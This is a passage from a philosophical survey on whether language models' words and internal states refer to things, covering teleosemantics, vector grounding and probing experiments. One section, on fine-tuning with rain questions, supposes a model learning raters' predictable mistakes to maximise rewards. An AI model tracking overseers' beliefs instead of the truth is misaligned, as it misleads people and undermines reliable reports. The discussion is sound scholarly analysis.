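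Hattiangadi and Schoubye also discuss Cappelen and Dever's principle that a system's word can refer to the dominant causal source of the information the system received in training. Millions of people are called Muhammad, but according to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a model has a single vector for the name. That vector may have no dominant source. Or its source may be the boxer Muhammad Ali, in which case a bank's chatbot would be referring to him when it told another Muhammad his credit score. They also point out that most effects do not represent their causes, so having a causal source would not be enough to make a vector a representation.

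Another way to resist the argument is to hold that a word's meaning is the role its concept plays in reasoning. This view suits "and" well, since someone who means *and* by a word infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers A from "A and B". A model can follow the same pattern. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can follow it too, with "on" and "off" in place of "true" and "false". In their view, following the pattern amounts to meaning *and* only if A and B stand for something that can be true or false, and a model's sentences don't express anything of that kind. This reply relies on the conclusion they have already drawn about the rest of a model's output, so it isn't an independent argument. If the names and predicates in a model's sentences do refer, the objection to "and" fails.

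People learn things from chatbots, which is awkward for the view that the outputs are meaningless. To explain this, Hattiangadi and Schoubye propose that readers supply an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced the text. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and the model answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. On their view, "bat" strictly means nothing here, but the reader takes it to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant and more likely to be informative. The reader therefore ends up with a true belief. Since the model has not asserted anything, the reader has not learned this from testimony, and they leave open how such knowledge works.

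Their account also needs to explain why the pretence so regularly leads readers to truths. Someone who read the ants' trail with the same pretence would learn something true about Peano only by luck. Unlike the trail, a model's output depends on a great deal of text by people who were writing about bats. An externalist will say that this dependence gives the output its meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept the dependence and treat the output as a useful sign, as smoke is a sign of fire, but then their disagreement with the externalist is narrower than their title suggests.

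### Slips of the tongue and two kinds of bat

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, also doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions, but they deny that meaning requires them. In one of their examples, someone who intends to say "tennis racket" says "tennis bat" by mistake, producing the word "bat" without intending to. In another, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child with a school test but accidentally texts it to a nurse, who goes on to test a patient. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions, and Stone and Stojnić think it would be bizarre to call the message's meaning an illusion.

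These examples count against requiring the speaker to intend a specific word, or a specific message for a specific reader, but they don't show that meaning needs no intentions at all. The thin intention is present in both cases, since the doctor chose English words and intended them in their ordinary senses, and the person who said "bat" was at least trying to speak English.

On Stone and Stojnić's account, which word a speaker utters depends on which item the speaker's mind selected from its store of words. Each item has its own history. "Racket" for the sports equipment goes back through French to Arabic, and "racket" for a noise is a Middle English coinage that imitates a sound. Selection also explains Sita's case, since she selected the word for the animal. Her case shows that something inside the speaker can settle what a word means, but not that it must be an intention. The two accounts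 are fairly close, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye's implicit intentions are also links between stored items and speech.

Models could have something similar. "Bat" starts with the same vector each time, but, as Stone and Stojnić point out, attention then adjusts the vector to its context, and in BERT the adjusted vectors clustered by sense. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's point about "Muhammad" has the same weakness. Their other reasons are not decisive either. Developers can turn off the randomness in a model's choice of tokens, and nobody thinks this would give the model intentions. The blogger anotherpanacea objects in *Denotation Without Answerability* that a description of neurons firing would not mention attitudes or intentions either, yet people have them.

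None of this shows that a model has a concept of bats, since its vectors might separate two patterns of words without representing anything else. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye define implicit beliefs by how internal units correspond to other things, so researchers can't tell whether a model has any just from a description of how it was built and trained, without also examining those units.

The weakest point in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is how demanding the required intentions are. If meaning needs thick intentions, models plausibly lack them, but so does Luke, who still refers to Peano. Luke does have thin intentions, but if those are enough, it is much less clear that a model has nothing that could serve the same purpose. Hattiangadi and Schoubye need something in between, specific enough to separate the two kinds of bat but undemanding enough for Luke to have. A model's vectors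 that differ by word sense might meet both requirements.

### Meaning from designers and from conventions

Other philosophers accept that models have no intentions and look for the source of meaning elsewhere. Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, finds it in the people who design the system. Wheeler and his son are both called Samuel and share an e-mail account. When their bank's computer sends "Message for SAMUEL", the name refers to only one of them, even though nobody at the bank had either man in mind. Standing arrangements between the bank and its customers are enough to settle which one. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" also displays a truth because its makers designed it to. Wheeler thinks ChatGPT's names refer because its designers set out to build something that gives true and relevant answers, and succeeded.

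Wheeler rejects Koch's view that training continues the chains of use behind names. He compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where it doesn't matter what Kant meant. He supports this with ChatGPT's descriptions of how it works, which are weak evidence and also mixed. In another passage produced for the essay, ChatGPT describes the vector for "Botticelli" as inheriting its shape from the community's use of the name, which sounds much more like Koch's view.

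Reference is also easier to explain in the bank example than in the chatbot's case. The customer filled in a form and meant himself by "Samuel", and the bank's software passed the name on. Stone and Stojnić object that chatbot designers don't arrange what a chatbot's output refers to in this way. The designers design the system, and training determines which expressions it produces and when.

Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, relies instead on the conventions of language. He distinguishes what words conventionally mean from what a speaker means by them. His example is the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka", which means that the dog barks. Someone who could tell the noun from the verb but didn't know what either meant could still utter it and say something true. J. L. Austin called an utterance of this minimal kind a phatic act. Green argues that models perform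 phatic acts because their output is sensitive to grammar, whereas grammar plays no part when dust happens to settle in the shape of the sentence. A model's words would then carry their usual meaning even if nobody meant anything by them. This account would apply to "and" and "every" as well as to names, so it would cover more words than Koch's.

Koch replies that phatic acts require an intention. A cough that sounds like "go" is not an utterance of the word, even if the person coughing speaks perfect English. He also imagines making up the name "Buguhajorishka" at random when, unknown to him, somebody has that name. Koch would not be referring to that person, although his grammar is correct. This second example is hard to answer, because knowing that a word is a noun does not connect it to a particular person. Green could add that the word must come from the language, as a name in a model's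 training text does. But then the name's history would connect it to its bearer, as in Koch's account.

### Names that a model invents

On Koch's and Green's accounts, a model uses words that already had a meaning. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) ask what happens when a model makes up a word. They begin by defending bibliotechnism, the view that a model is like a library or a photocopier, a technology that passes on what people have written and has no beliefs, desires or intentions of its own. The word "Shakespeare" in a biography has basic meaning because someone with intentions wrote it. The same word on a photocopied page has derivative meaning, which it gets from the original even if the copier made the page by accident.

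One objection is that models produce sentences nobody has written before. To answer it, Lederman and Mahowald first consider a simple program that copies words at random from a collection of texts. Each word would still have derivative meaning, but if the program happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because the words would be in that order only by chance. A second program copies the same sentence from its texts but replaces the name with another, producing "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is new and false, but it is meaningful because the program preserved the structure of a meaningful sentence.

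A model has no single sentence to work from, so it must preserve something more general. Preserving grammar is not enough, because a sentence can be grammatical but meaningless, like "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." Lederman and Mahowald propose that the model preserves *intelligibility*, where a string is intelligible in English if someone could understand it according to the conventions of English. A model mostly produces intelligible text when trained on intelligible text, and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. This suggests that its output depends in the right way on the intelligibility of its training text.

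Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model responds only to statistical proxies for intelligibility. If people spoke English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings, a model trained on it could end up with the same weights. An externalist would expect this, since internal duplicates on Earth and Twin Earth also refer to different liquids. The model trained on English* would also produce sentences that speakers of English* could understand. A photocopier responds only to marks on paper, yet its copies keep their meaning.

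The library view can therefore explain new sentences made of old words. It has more trouble with new names. Lederman and Mahowald's main example, which they ran on GPT-4, goes like this:

1. The user asks the model to pick a historical person and refer to that person by an unrelated, made-up name. It must give true facts but never reveal who the person is, so that the user can guess.
2. The model produces a description of "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was arrested and executed in the Thermidorian Reaction.
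3. A reader concludes that this is Maximilien Robespierre and can check each sentence against his life. This makes sense only if "Marion Starlight" refers to him.
4. Nobody in the training text used "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald stipulate this as part of what counts as success, though Lederman and Mahowald suggested in an earlier draft that researchers could check it with a model whose training text they controlled.
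5. So the name has no earlier use from which to inherit its reference. "Committee of Public Safety" has derivative meaning, but "Marion Starlight" does not get its meaning by being copied.

In a second task, a model draws a new picture with typed characters, names its parts and describes the picture using those names. Even the things named did not exist before, so no earlier text could have referred to them. Lederman and Mahowald thought models at the time could easily do this.

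Someone who holds the library view could look for another human source of the new name's meaning, or could deny that it has one. Lederman and Mahowald discuss five replies:

1. **Human feedback in training gives the name its reference.** They expect that models without such feedback could do the task well enough for their names to have an equal claim to refer.
2. **The developers' intentions cover new names.** The maker of a precise thermometer intends it to report temperatures that nobody has thought about. But one team might build a model as a chatbot while another built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first team's model produced meaningful names.
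3. **The user intends the name to stand for whoever the text describes.** They imagine that a random process happens to produce the same prompt. They judge that the name would still refer to Robespierre, though no user intended anything.
4. **Readers give the name its meaning.** They find this the most promising of the replies on which the name is meaningful. It risks giving meaning to words that the wind writes in sand, or to a frog whose croak sounds like "rain" and reliably comes before wet weather.
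5. **The new name means nothing.** They have some sympathy with this reply, which keeps the library view for most of a model's output. Its cost is denying that text which seems meaningful is meaningful.

Their answer to the third reply is less convincing than their other answers. By their own standard, a randomly assembled prompt would be a string of meaningful words with no meaning as a whole, so it is unclear why an answer to it should refer to anyone. In the actual experiment, a person wrote the prompt and specified what the new name was for. Similarly, when hospital software generates a number for each new patient, the number refers to the patient because people adopted a rule in advance, even though the software has no intentions.

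Lederman and Mahowald think the example is some evidence that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions, because the usual theory of naming would then apply. On that theory, someone who coins a name must intend it for a particular individual, and can't rely on the thin intention to use it as others do, since nobody else has used it. If models don't have intentions, we need either a new theory of how names begin or a reason to deny that these names refer. Lederman and Mahowald think the evidence is especially strong for interpretivists, who hold that to have a belief is to behave in ways best explained by attributing that belief. Stone and Stojnić offer the beginnings of a rival theory, on which speakers coin words through conventional moves in a conversation and need no special intention.

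Even if the model is making a conventional move, we would still have to settle whom the new name stands for. Saint-Just and Couthon, two other members of the Committee of Public Safety, were executed with Robespierre. In the longer extract from the earlier draft, Marion Starlight's pamphlet argues for the rights of the third estate, and the best-known pamphlet on that subject was by Sieyès, who outlived the Revolution by decades. If a person had written the description, we could ask whom they had in mind. In the model's case, the output doesn't show whether the network had selected one man before it produced the details or the details gradually narrowed the candidates.

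In a footnote to the draft, Lederman and Mahowald accept that some philosophers will prefer to explain the model's behaviour by internal representations that fall short of beliefs and intentions, and they consider the example better evidence for such representations. If an activation carried information about Robespierre throughout the answer, and altering it changed the details, it would be a good candidate for what ties "Marion Starlight" to him.

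## Theories of content applied to a model's internal states

Even if researchers found an activation that carried information about Robespierre throughout the Marion Starlight answer, they would still need a reason to say that it was *about* him. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age because trees add a ring each year, but the rings aren't about anything, and a tree can't be mistaken about its age. Philosophers have long argued over what a brain state needs, besides carrying information, to be about something, and some now apply their answers to language models.

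### Why correlation leaves no room for error

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever regularly causes it. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (machine learning), use an argument of Jerry Fodor's to explain why this fails. Suppose a certain state occurs in a woman's brain whenever she sees a dog, and one day a horse in poor light causes the same state. We want to say that she has mistaken a horse for a dog. But horses in poor light are now among the causes of the state, so on the simple theory it represents *dog or horse in poor light*, and she was right. The same reasoning applies to every apparent mistake, so on this theory a state can never misrepresent. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The theory also doesn't determine which link in a causal chain the state represents, since the light reflected from the dog and the image on the retina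 cause the state as regularly as the dog does.

Fred Dretske developed an informational theory of content in the early 1980s. In it, a signal carries the information that a dog is present only if, given the signal, it is certain that a dog is present. On this definition there is no false information, because a signal that sometimes occurs without a dog does not carry the information that there is one. Dretske later held that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, even when it fails to do so on a given occasion. Godfrey-Smith, in *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, traces the approach based on biological function to work by Ruth Millikan and David Papineau in the mid-1980s.

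Correlation is an especially poor guide to what the internal states of large networks represent. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models have more possible chance correlations between their activations and the property a researcher is looking for. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, they no longer found many of the similarities that others had reported between different models' internal states.

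### What selection adds

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals still have hearts, since it kept their ancestors alive. On the most common account of biological function, this history makes pumping the heart's function, so a heart that stops pumping fails to do what it is supposed to do.

Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea apply the same idea to internal states. When a fly crosses a frog's field of view, cells in the frog's retina fire and its tongue shoots out. Frogs have these cells because the cells helped earlier frogs catch flies. If someone flicks a small pellet past the frog, the same cells fire and the frog strikes at it. On the simple theory, the cells represent flies or pellets, so they represent the pellet accurately. The teleosemantic theory implies that they misrepresent the pellet as prey, because pellets played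 no part in why frogs have these cells.

Teleosemantics doesn't require a close correlation between a state and what it represents. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, gives the example of monkeys that run into trees when they hear a leopard call, look up at an eagle call and look down at a snake call. Following Millikan, Papineau distinguishes the producer of a call from its consumers, the monkeys that respond. The call represents the circumstance in which the consumers' response would help them survive. Running up a tree helps against leopards, so the call that prompts it means that there is a leopard, even if most such calls are false alarms. A nervous monkey may well give many false alarms, because missing one leopard is worse than climbing a tree for nothing.

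Shea's version of the theory is easier to apply to machines because it allows functions to come from learning through feedback as well as from evolution. It also requires that a system *use* the information a state carries, so a successful probe without an intervention is not enough to establish representation.

### The vector grounding argument

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) apply theories of this kind to language models. They ask Harnad's question about a model's vectors and argue that some of its internal states and outputs can be about things outside language. They don't claim that models have minds or understand anything, and they point out that neurons in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding them. Their argument reverses the order of explanation in the debate about Peano, where Koch tried to show that a model's words inherit reference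 from human words, whatever its internal states are like. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that outputs get their meaning from the internal states that help produce them.

They begin by separating five things that researchers call grounding:

1. **Referential grounding** connects a representation to something in the world, as a map of Paris is connected to the city.
2. **Sensorimotor grounding** connects a word to representations of perception and movement, such as "football" to the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick.
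3. **Relational grounding** connects words to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried".
4. **Communicative grounding** is the process by which speakers reach a shared interpretation, for instance by asking each other to clarify.
5. **Epistemic grounding** connects words to a store of information. MYCIN, an early medical program, looked up a patient's symptoms in its rules about blood infections.

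Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that referential grounding is the basic kind because the others connect representations only to more representations. A mental image of a pitch or an entry in a database must itself be about something before it can help give a word its meaning. They allow a partial exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may come entirely from the inferences people draw with them. If their argument is right, Harnad's solution is incomplete, because it connects symbols to sensory representations without explaining what connects those representations to the world.

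Referential grounding has two conditions. The information condition is that a state carries information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of causes. The selection condition is that evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carried that information.

The information condition is fairly easy to meet. People wrote the training text, and what they wrote depended partly on what they had seen and done. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others say or write, but their thoughts are still about uranium. A model depends on people's reports for everything, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this is a substantial difference from the biological case.

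Their main argument for the selection condition concerns fine-tuning. In a draft from June 2025, they give a simplified example:

1. Developers start with a model that already follows instructions.
2. Judges compare pairs of its answers, and in each pair they prefer the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods.
3. A training algorithm changes the weights so that the model becomes more likely to give answers like the preferred ones.
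4. Some internal states help to produce true answers because they carry information about the relevant facts. Training preserves or strengthens them for that reason.
5. Those states now have the function of carrying that information. When one occurs in the wrong circumstances, it misrepresents.

A model that sometimes invents facts can therefore still have states about the world if training gave those states a standard that depends on the facts, since a state can have such a standard without meeting it.

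Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, draws a similar contrast between pretraining and feedback training. In pretraining, any gain in truthfulness is a side effect of predicting words better. In feedback training, an answer can be penalized because it is false or unhelpful, so its falsity helps explain the model's later behavior.

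Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is a "relatively marginal procedure" and that models were already impressive without it. He thinks it would be odd if such a procedure made the difference between having content and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that they are not trying to explain why models are impressive. Simple animals have states with content, and a complex system might produce impressive outputs without having any such states. This answers Grindrod's objection as stated, but a related problem remains, because pretraining builds most of the states that fine-tuning later relies on. Fine-tuning gives one of these states a new function only if it preserves the state because of what the state contributes to true answers, rather than merely leaving it unchanged. Whether this happens is an empirical question about each state.

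In a comment on a summary that Coelho Mollo and Millière published on a philosophy blog, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also tune the controllers in ordinary machinery so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. By the same reasoning, an oven's thermostat might represent the temperature. Many teleosemanticists could accept this, since they already credit bacteria with representations, but it shows that little follows from the fact that a state has content.

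The case for pretraining alone is more tentative. Because the same situation can be described in many ways, a network that stored a separate prediction for every wording would need much more capacity than one that inferred the situation and predicted from that. Board games are the clearest example. Many sequences of moves lead to the same position, and the legal next moves depend only on the position and whose turn it is, so tracking the board helps a network predict moves. Experiments suggest that some networks do track it. Most text isn't governed by rules this strict, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think pretraining is most likely to produce grounded states in domains where it is.

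The 2025 draft also suggests that several worked examples in a prompt could briefly select patterns of activation that suit the task, without changing the weights. It is less clear that this counts as selection. In the frog and in fine-tuning, success explains why a state persists or recurs, but here the pattern may last no longer than the conversation.

### Images and bodies

If a model trained only on text can meet both conditions, it doesn't need a camera or a body. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that neither would be enough. Their example for images is CLIP, which learned to match pictures with their captions. It was trained only to find the right pairs, and they doubt that this gave its states the function of representing anything beyond the match. Their doubt seems too strong given what they say about pretraining. A caption usually mentions a dog because there was a dog in front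 of the camera, so tracking dogs would be an efficient way to match pictures with captions, just as tracking the board is an efficient way to predict moves.

The example about bodies is more convincing. In SayCan, a language model breaks a person's request into simple steps, and separate software moves the robot. Nobody trained the language model further on whether the robot succeeded. Its states have the same history as before engineers attached it to the robot, so on this theory they have the same content.

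Newer robotic systems, by contrast, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, learn from combinations of images, language, and the robot's own position and movements. Training can then preserve a state because it helps the robot do something like pick up a cup, and whether the robot succeeds depends on where the cup is. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that at least some states in such systems have been selected in this way.

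### Rain or the word "rain"

A harder objection is that a model's states might be about words rather than the things they refer to. An example with invented numbers shows how the theories handle this objection. Suppose a state is active when a model reads 100 of the documents in its training text. Of these, 98 contain the word "rain", and it was raining where the writer was in 40 cases. The other two contain "drizzle". Is the state about rain or about the word?

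On Dretske's strict definition, the state does not carry the information that the word "rain" is present, because the state also occurs in two documents that lack the word. It is even further from carrying the information that it was raining where the writer was. But given the state, it is certain that the document contains "rain" or "drizzle". The disjunction problem therefore arises again, because if the state represents whatever it carries information about in this sense, it represents that "rain" or "drizzle" is present, and its occurrence in the two "drizzle" documents cannot be an error.

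A looser definition requires only that the state make something more probable. Suppose "rain" appears in 1 per cent of documents and it is raining for 10 per cent of writers. When the state is active, the probability of the word rises from 1 to 98 per cent, and the probability of rain rises from 10 to 40 per cent. The state therefore carries information about both. If its content is whatever it correlates with most strongly, its content is the word. And if it was raining for 40 per cent of all the writers who used the word, someone who already knew that the word was present would learn nothing more about the weather from the state.

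In teleosemantics, a state's content depends on why training kept the state, not on how often the state occurs alongside what it represents. An alarm call can mean *leopard* even when leopards are usually absent. In a network, the later layers are the consumers, and in pretraining they might respond to the state by raising the probability of tokens such as "wet" and "umbrella". This response succeeds when those tokens come next. It worked just as well for the 60 writers who had dry weather, so rain at the time of writing doesn't explain why training kept the state. On this theory, the best candidates for the state's content are that the word is present or, if the state is also active for texts about overflowing gutters that never use the word, that the text describes rain.

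*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, similarly concludes that pretraining in general leads activations to represent statistics about which words occur together. Hattiangadi and Schoubye thought that any beliefs a model might have would also be about such statistics. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant asks what a whole language model represents, in the sense that a scientific model represents a planet or an economy. Ruyant argues that it represents a class of appropriate language defined by the model's makers, and not the world directly.

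But the figure of 40 out of 100 counts only against attributing the content *it is raining here now* to the state. A state could stand for rain without indicating that any is falling, as the word "rain" does when someone writes "it hardly ever rains in Lima" on a dry day. Teleosemantics works best for states that act like detectors, such as the frog's, and is harder to apply to a state that contributes *rain* to many different thoughts. A language model would need states of this second kind to represent most of what people write about.

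Now suppose developers fine-tune the model on 200 questions about whether it rained in a certain town on a certain day. The model says yes when the state is active and no when it is not. In one version of the training, the developers check each answer against the actual weather. In the other, raters reward the answers they believe, and they are wrong about 20 of the days. The number of rewards depends on what the state follows:

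| What the state follows | Rewards for true answers | Rewards for answers raters believe |
|---|---:|---:|
| The weather | 200 | 180 |
| The raters' beliefs | 180 | 200 |

Training that rewards true answers favours a state that tracks whether it rained. If training preserves the state for that reason, its content is that it rained on the day in question, and teleosemantics gives the answer Coelho Mollo and Millière want. But if training rewards answers that match what raters believe, it favours a state that tracks their beliefs. The state's content would then be that raters think it rained, so it would not misrepresent anything when the model answers yes about a dry day that raters remember as wet.

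This second outcome is possible only if the model can predict the raters' mistakes. If they always assume that November days were wet, for example, a model could learn this habit and collect all 200 rewards. If the mistakes are random, the model can't predict them, and following the weather is the best available strategy. The weather would then explain the 180 rewards, and the raters' beliefs would only link the weather to the reward, much as light links the fly to the frog. So a few mistaken raters don't turn every state into a representation of opinions, but shared and predictable mistakes might. Such mistakes also make it harder to get a model to report what it knows.

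*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards human beliefs rather than the world. That is a risk when people judge the answers, but developers also reward models for programs that pass tests and for mathematical answers that software can check, where nobody's opinion of the particular answer decides the reward. In the rain example, even the first version of the training relies on some record of the weather, which can also be wrong. The frog's case doesn't depend on a record in this way, because the frog has to eat actual flies to survive, not things that only look like them.

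Philosophers haven't agreed on what the frog represents either. Neander thought its state represented something small, dark and moving, while Millikan thought it represented food. In the 2025 draft, Coelho Mollo and Millière dismiss traditional worries about exactly which content a state has, because they think these worries are no longer compelling once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. This may be a fair response about frogs, since flies are usually both small dark things and food. It is less satisfying for language models, because a state that tracks the weather and one that tracks opinions about the weather would lead a model to give different answers.

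### A network whose weights arose by chance

If content depends on history, a perfect copy without the history lacks the content. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a man. This Swampman walks and talks like the original, but evolution never shaped his brain and he has never learned anything. Classical teleosemantics implies that his states represent nothing, which many philosophers find hard to accept. Shea accepts this implication for the moment Swampman appears but, as Landau and Keren explain, holds that his states can acquire content once he starts to interact with his surroundings and learn from feedback.

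In their 2025 draft, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a language model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. The two models give identical answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that only the trained one has states about the world. Nothing in the other model's history makes some of its outputs successes and others failures, so there is no standard by which its states could misrepresent. Even brief fine-tuning would begin to supply such a standard.

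The comparison between the chance network and the ants' trail is only partly fair. The trail is a single lucky sentence, whereas the network would go on answering new questions correctly for as long as anyone used it. Once someone typed in a report about a flood, the network's activations would carry information about the report, and so indirectly about the flood. The network would then meet the information condition but still fail the selection condition, so the case tests whether selection is necessary. People who want a theory of content to explain what a system can do will be inclined to say it isn't.

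In a second case, one model is pretrained and fine-tuned, while another is only pretrained but happens to end up with exactly the same weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the second model has whatever content pretraining can provide but lacks the content the first got from fine-tuning. This is close to Søgaard's case of the two identical files. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that such files can differ in content, though they make no claim about understanding.

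The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* notes that an algorithm optimized the language model, a person optimized the algorithm, and evolution optimized the person. A theory could require every purpose to trace back to evolution in this way, but according to the post, this requirement isn't needed. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account doesn't need it either, since the selection process they rely on is training.

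### Whether the world-connection is only borrowed

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that teleosemantics cannot be applied to language models in the same way as to frogs. On this view, animals are connected to the world before they have any language. A cat tracks a mouse's position and speed, and a child has already met cats before she learns the word for them. Selection acts on animals through their dealings with the world, since a frog that strikes at shadows goes hungry, but it acts on a language model through the quality of its language. Raters use facts when they judge an answer, but the model is connected to those facts only through the raters.

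A model can be compared to a dog trained to find explosives. As far as the dog can tell, explosives are neither food nor danger, and it learns to find them because a handler gives it treats. The handler sets the standard of success. Yet it seems right to say that something in the dog's brain represents the smell of explosives, and that the dog has made an error if it sits down beside a harmless suitcase. So an internal state can represent something even when somebody else sets the standard. But the dog can smell the explosives for itself, and a model that only reads text has nothing comparable.

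Cojocariu's stronger objection is that a model's states are not coupled to fire in the way teleosemantics was designed to describe. While a fly is in front of the frog, it controls the firing of the frog's cells, and the firing stops when the fly goes away. Fires are among the distant causes of a model's weights, because people who had seen fires wrote about them, but no fire controls the model's states now. Cojocariu calls this relation causal ancestry.

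Coupling can't be necessary for every representation, because people think about Peano and nobody alive is coupled to him. Cojocariu can reply that people build their thoughts about Peano out of many other states that are coupled to the world. The disagreement is then about whether all of a system's representations could be indirect. Coelho Mollo and Millière think they could, provided that training selected them for the information they carry. Cojocariu thinks selection gives states content only in a creature already in contact with its surroundings.

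Cojocariu illustrates the objection with settlers who take a language model to Mars, where gravity is 0.38 of Earth's and going outside without protection is fatal. The settlers' use of "heavy", "outside" and "storm" gradually changes to suit their new life. The model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air, and its associations change only when someone trains it on the settlers' writing. Cojocariu compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars.

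A map of Earth is still about Earth when someone takes it to Mars. The Mars example shows that the model's weights don't update when the world changes, which matters to anyone who relies on the model, but a state can be out of date and still be about something. Settlers could also tell the model in a prompt that they were on Mars, and its activations would change at once even though its weights stayed the same.

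Cojocariu concludes that no evaluation conducted in language could distinguish a grounded system from an ungrounded one with a good enough command of words. This is plausible for conversational tests, but Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions concern a model's training and internal states, which researchers can study without asking it anything. Cojocariu replies that better tools for examining networks would not help, because their results would also be described in language. But biologists also describe frogs in language, and Cojocariu is confident that frogs are grounded.

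### Tools and contents without human names

The contrast between ancestry and coupling is less clear for systems that use tools. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is raining in Bergen. The chatbot queries a weather service, receives a line of text with the current rainfall and answers yes. If the rain stops and the person asks again, the service returns a different line and the answer changes. The present weather in Bergen therefore controls some of the system's states, through a rain gauge and the text the service returns.

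It is harder to say which part of such a system represents the rain. In their blog summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière list several candidates, including the base model, the temporary state of the whole system, a planning component, and an extended cycle of tool use. On a teleosemantic theory, the answer should depend on what training selected. If developers rewarded the complete system for correct final answers, the complete cycle might have the function of tracking the weather, while the base model's states got their functions earlier and for other purposes. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components may need different accounts of how they get their content.

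They also leave open whether theories designed for animals are the right ones for networks. They say any replacement should separate content from mere correlation, explain how error is possible, identify the states that carry content and help to predict what happens when researchers change those states. *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* (Mallory 2026) starts with a simpler case than a chatbot, applying teleosemantics to Word2Vec, a 2013 algorithm that turns words into vectors.

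Finally, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that a model's states have content that matches no human concept. Training text comes from people, but the pressures of training are unlike anything in human life, and a model may divide up the world in whatever way helps it to predict text or earn rewards. The frog is a similar case, since "fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing" are all attempts to put into English a distinction that frogs make for their own purposes. In the rain example, a state could be active for drizzle, burst pipes and cancelled cricket matches but not for a tropical downpour. Researchers who had labelled it "rain" would have to find out what those cases have in common for the model, and there might be no word for it.

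## Experiments that decode and alter internal states

Researchers who have labelled a state "rain" can test the label with probes, which show what information the activations carry, and with interventions, which show whether the model uses that information.

### Colours, places and dates

Colour was an early subject for probing because psychologists had already measured how similar colours look to people. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) studied BERT and two similar models, all trained only on text. They placed each colour term in 366 simple sentences of the same few types and averaged the activations. They then ranked pairs drawn from 18 common terms, first by how similar the activations were and then by how similar the colours look. They scored how well the two rankings matched, with 1 meaning complete agreement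 and 0 meaning no relationship.

BERT's best layer scored 0.24 on these sentences. That score is statistically significant, but fastText, a much simpler system that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23. A probe trained to predict a colour's exact coordinates also did only slightly better with BERT than with fastText. Terms that often occur in set phrases, such as "Red Army", matched the colours less well, which suggests the match depends on how people use the words. In preliminary tests, models that had also learned from images or video gave much the same results.

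Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a geographic map from Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models and saved the activations at the last token of each name. They then trained a linear probe, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of a vector's entries, to give each place's latitude and longitude. They did the same for places in the United States and New York, and for three sets of dates. The scores (R²) below are for names that the probe had not been trained on. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

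| What the probe predicted | R², largest Llama-2 model |
|---|---:|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.91 |
| Location of places in the United States | 0.86 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.36 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.89 |
| Date of news headlines | 0.75 |

Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the geography in the world map might come from the probe instead of the model. If the model's activations indicated only which country a place is in, the probe could learn from its own training data where each country is, and score well by putting every French town in the middle of France. To test this, they left whole countries out of the probe's training. The average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a scale where random guessing gives 0.5. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong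 coordinates. They called this weak evidence that the model itself has a map, because the activations might still indicate a hierarchy of regions that cross national borders.

Later work has made the map look less impressive. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the test on Gurnee and Tegmark's data with fixed word vectors, which are built from statistics on which words occur together. These vectors also predicted where places are and when people died. Language models often did better, but mostly at putting places in the right country and people in the right century, and much less at ordering them within those groups. Much of their remaining advantage came from identifying which Paris or Muhammad a name stood for. When each Wikipedia entry had its own fixed vector, the vectors did as well as the smallest Llama-2 model on years of death.

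*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers an explanation. How often two place names or two words for times occur together depends mainly on how far apart the places or times are. The paper proves that this pattern is enough, in simple word-vector models, to arrange places on a curved sheet and the points of a repeating cycle in a circle. Larger language models show similar shapes.

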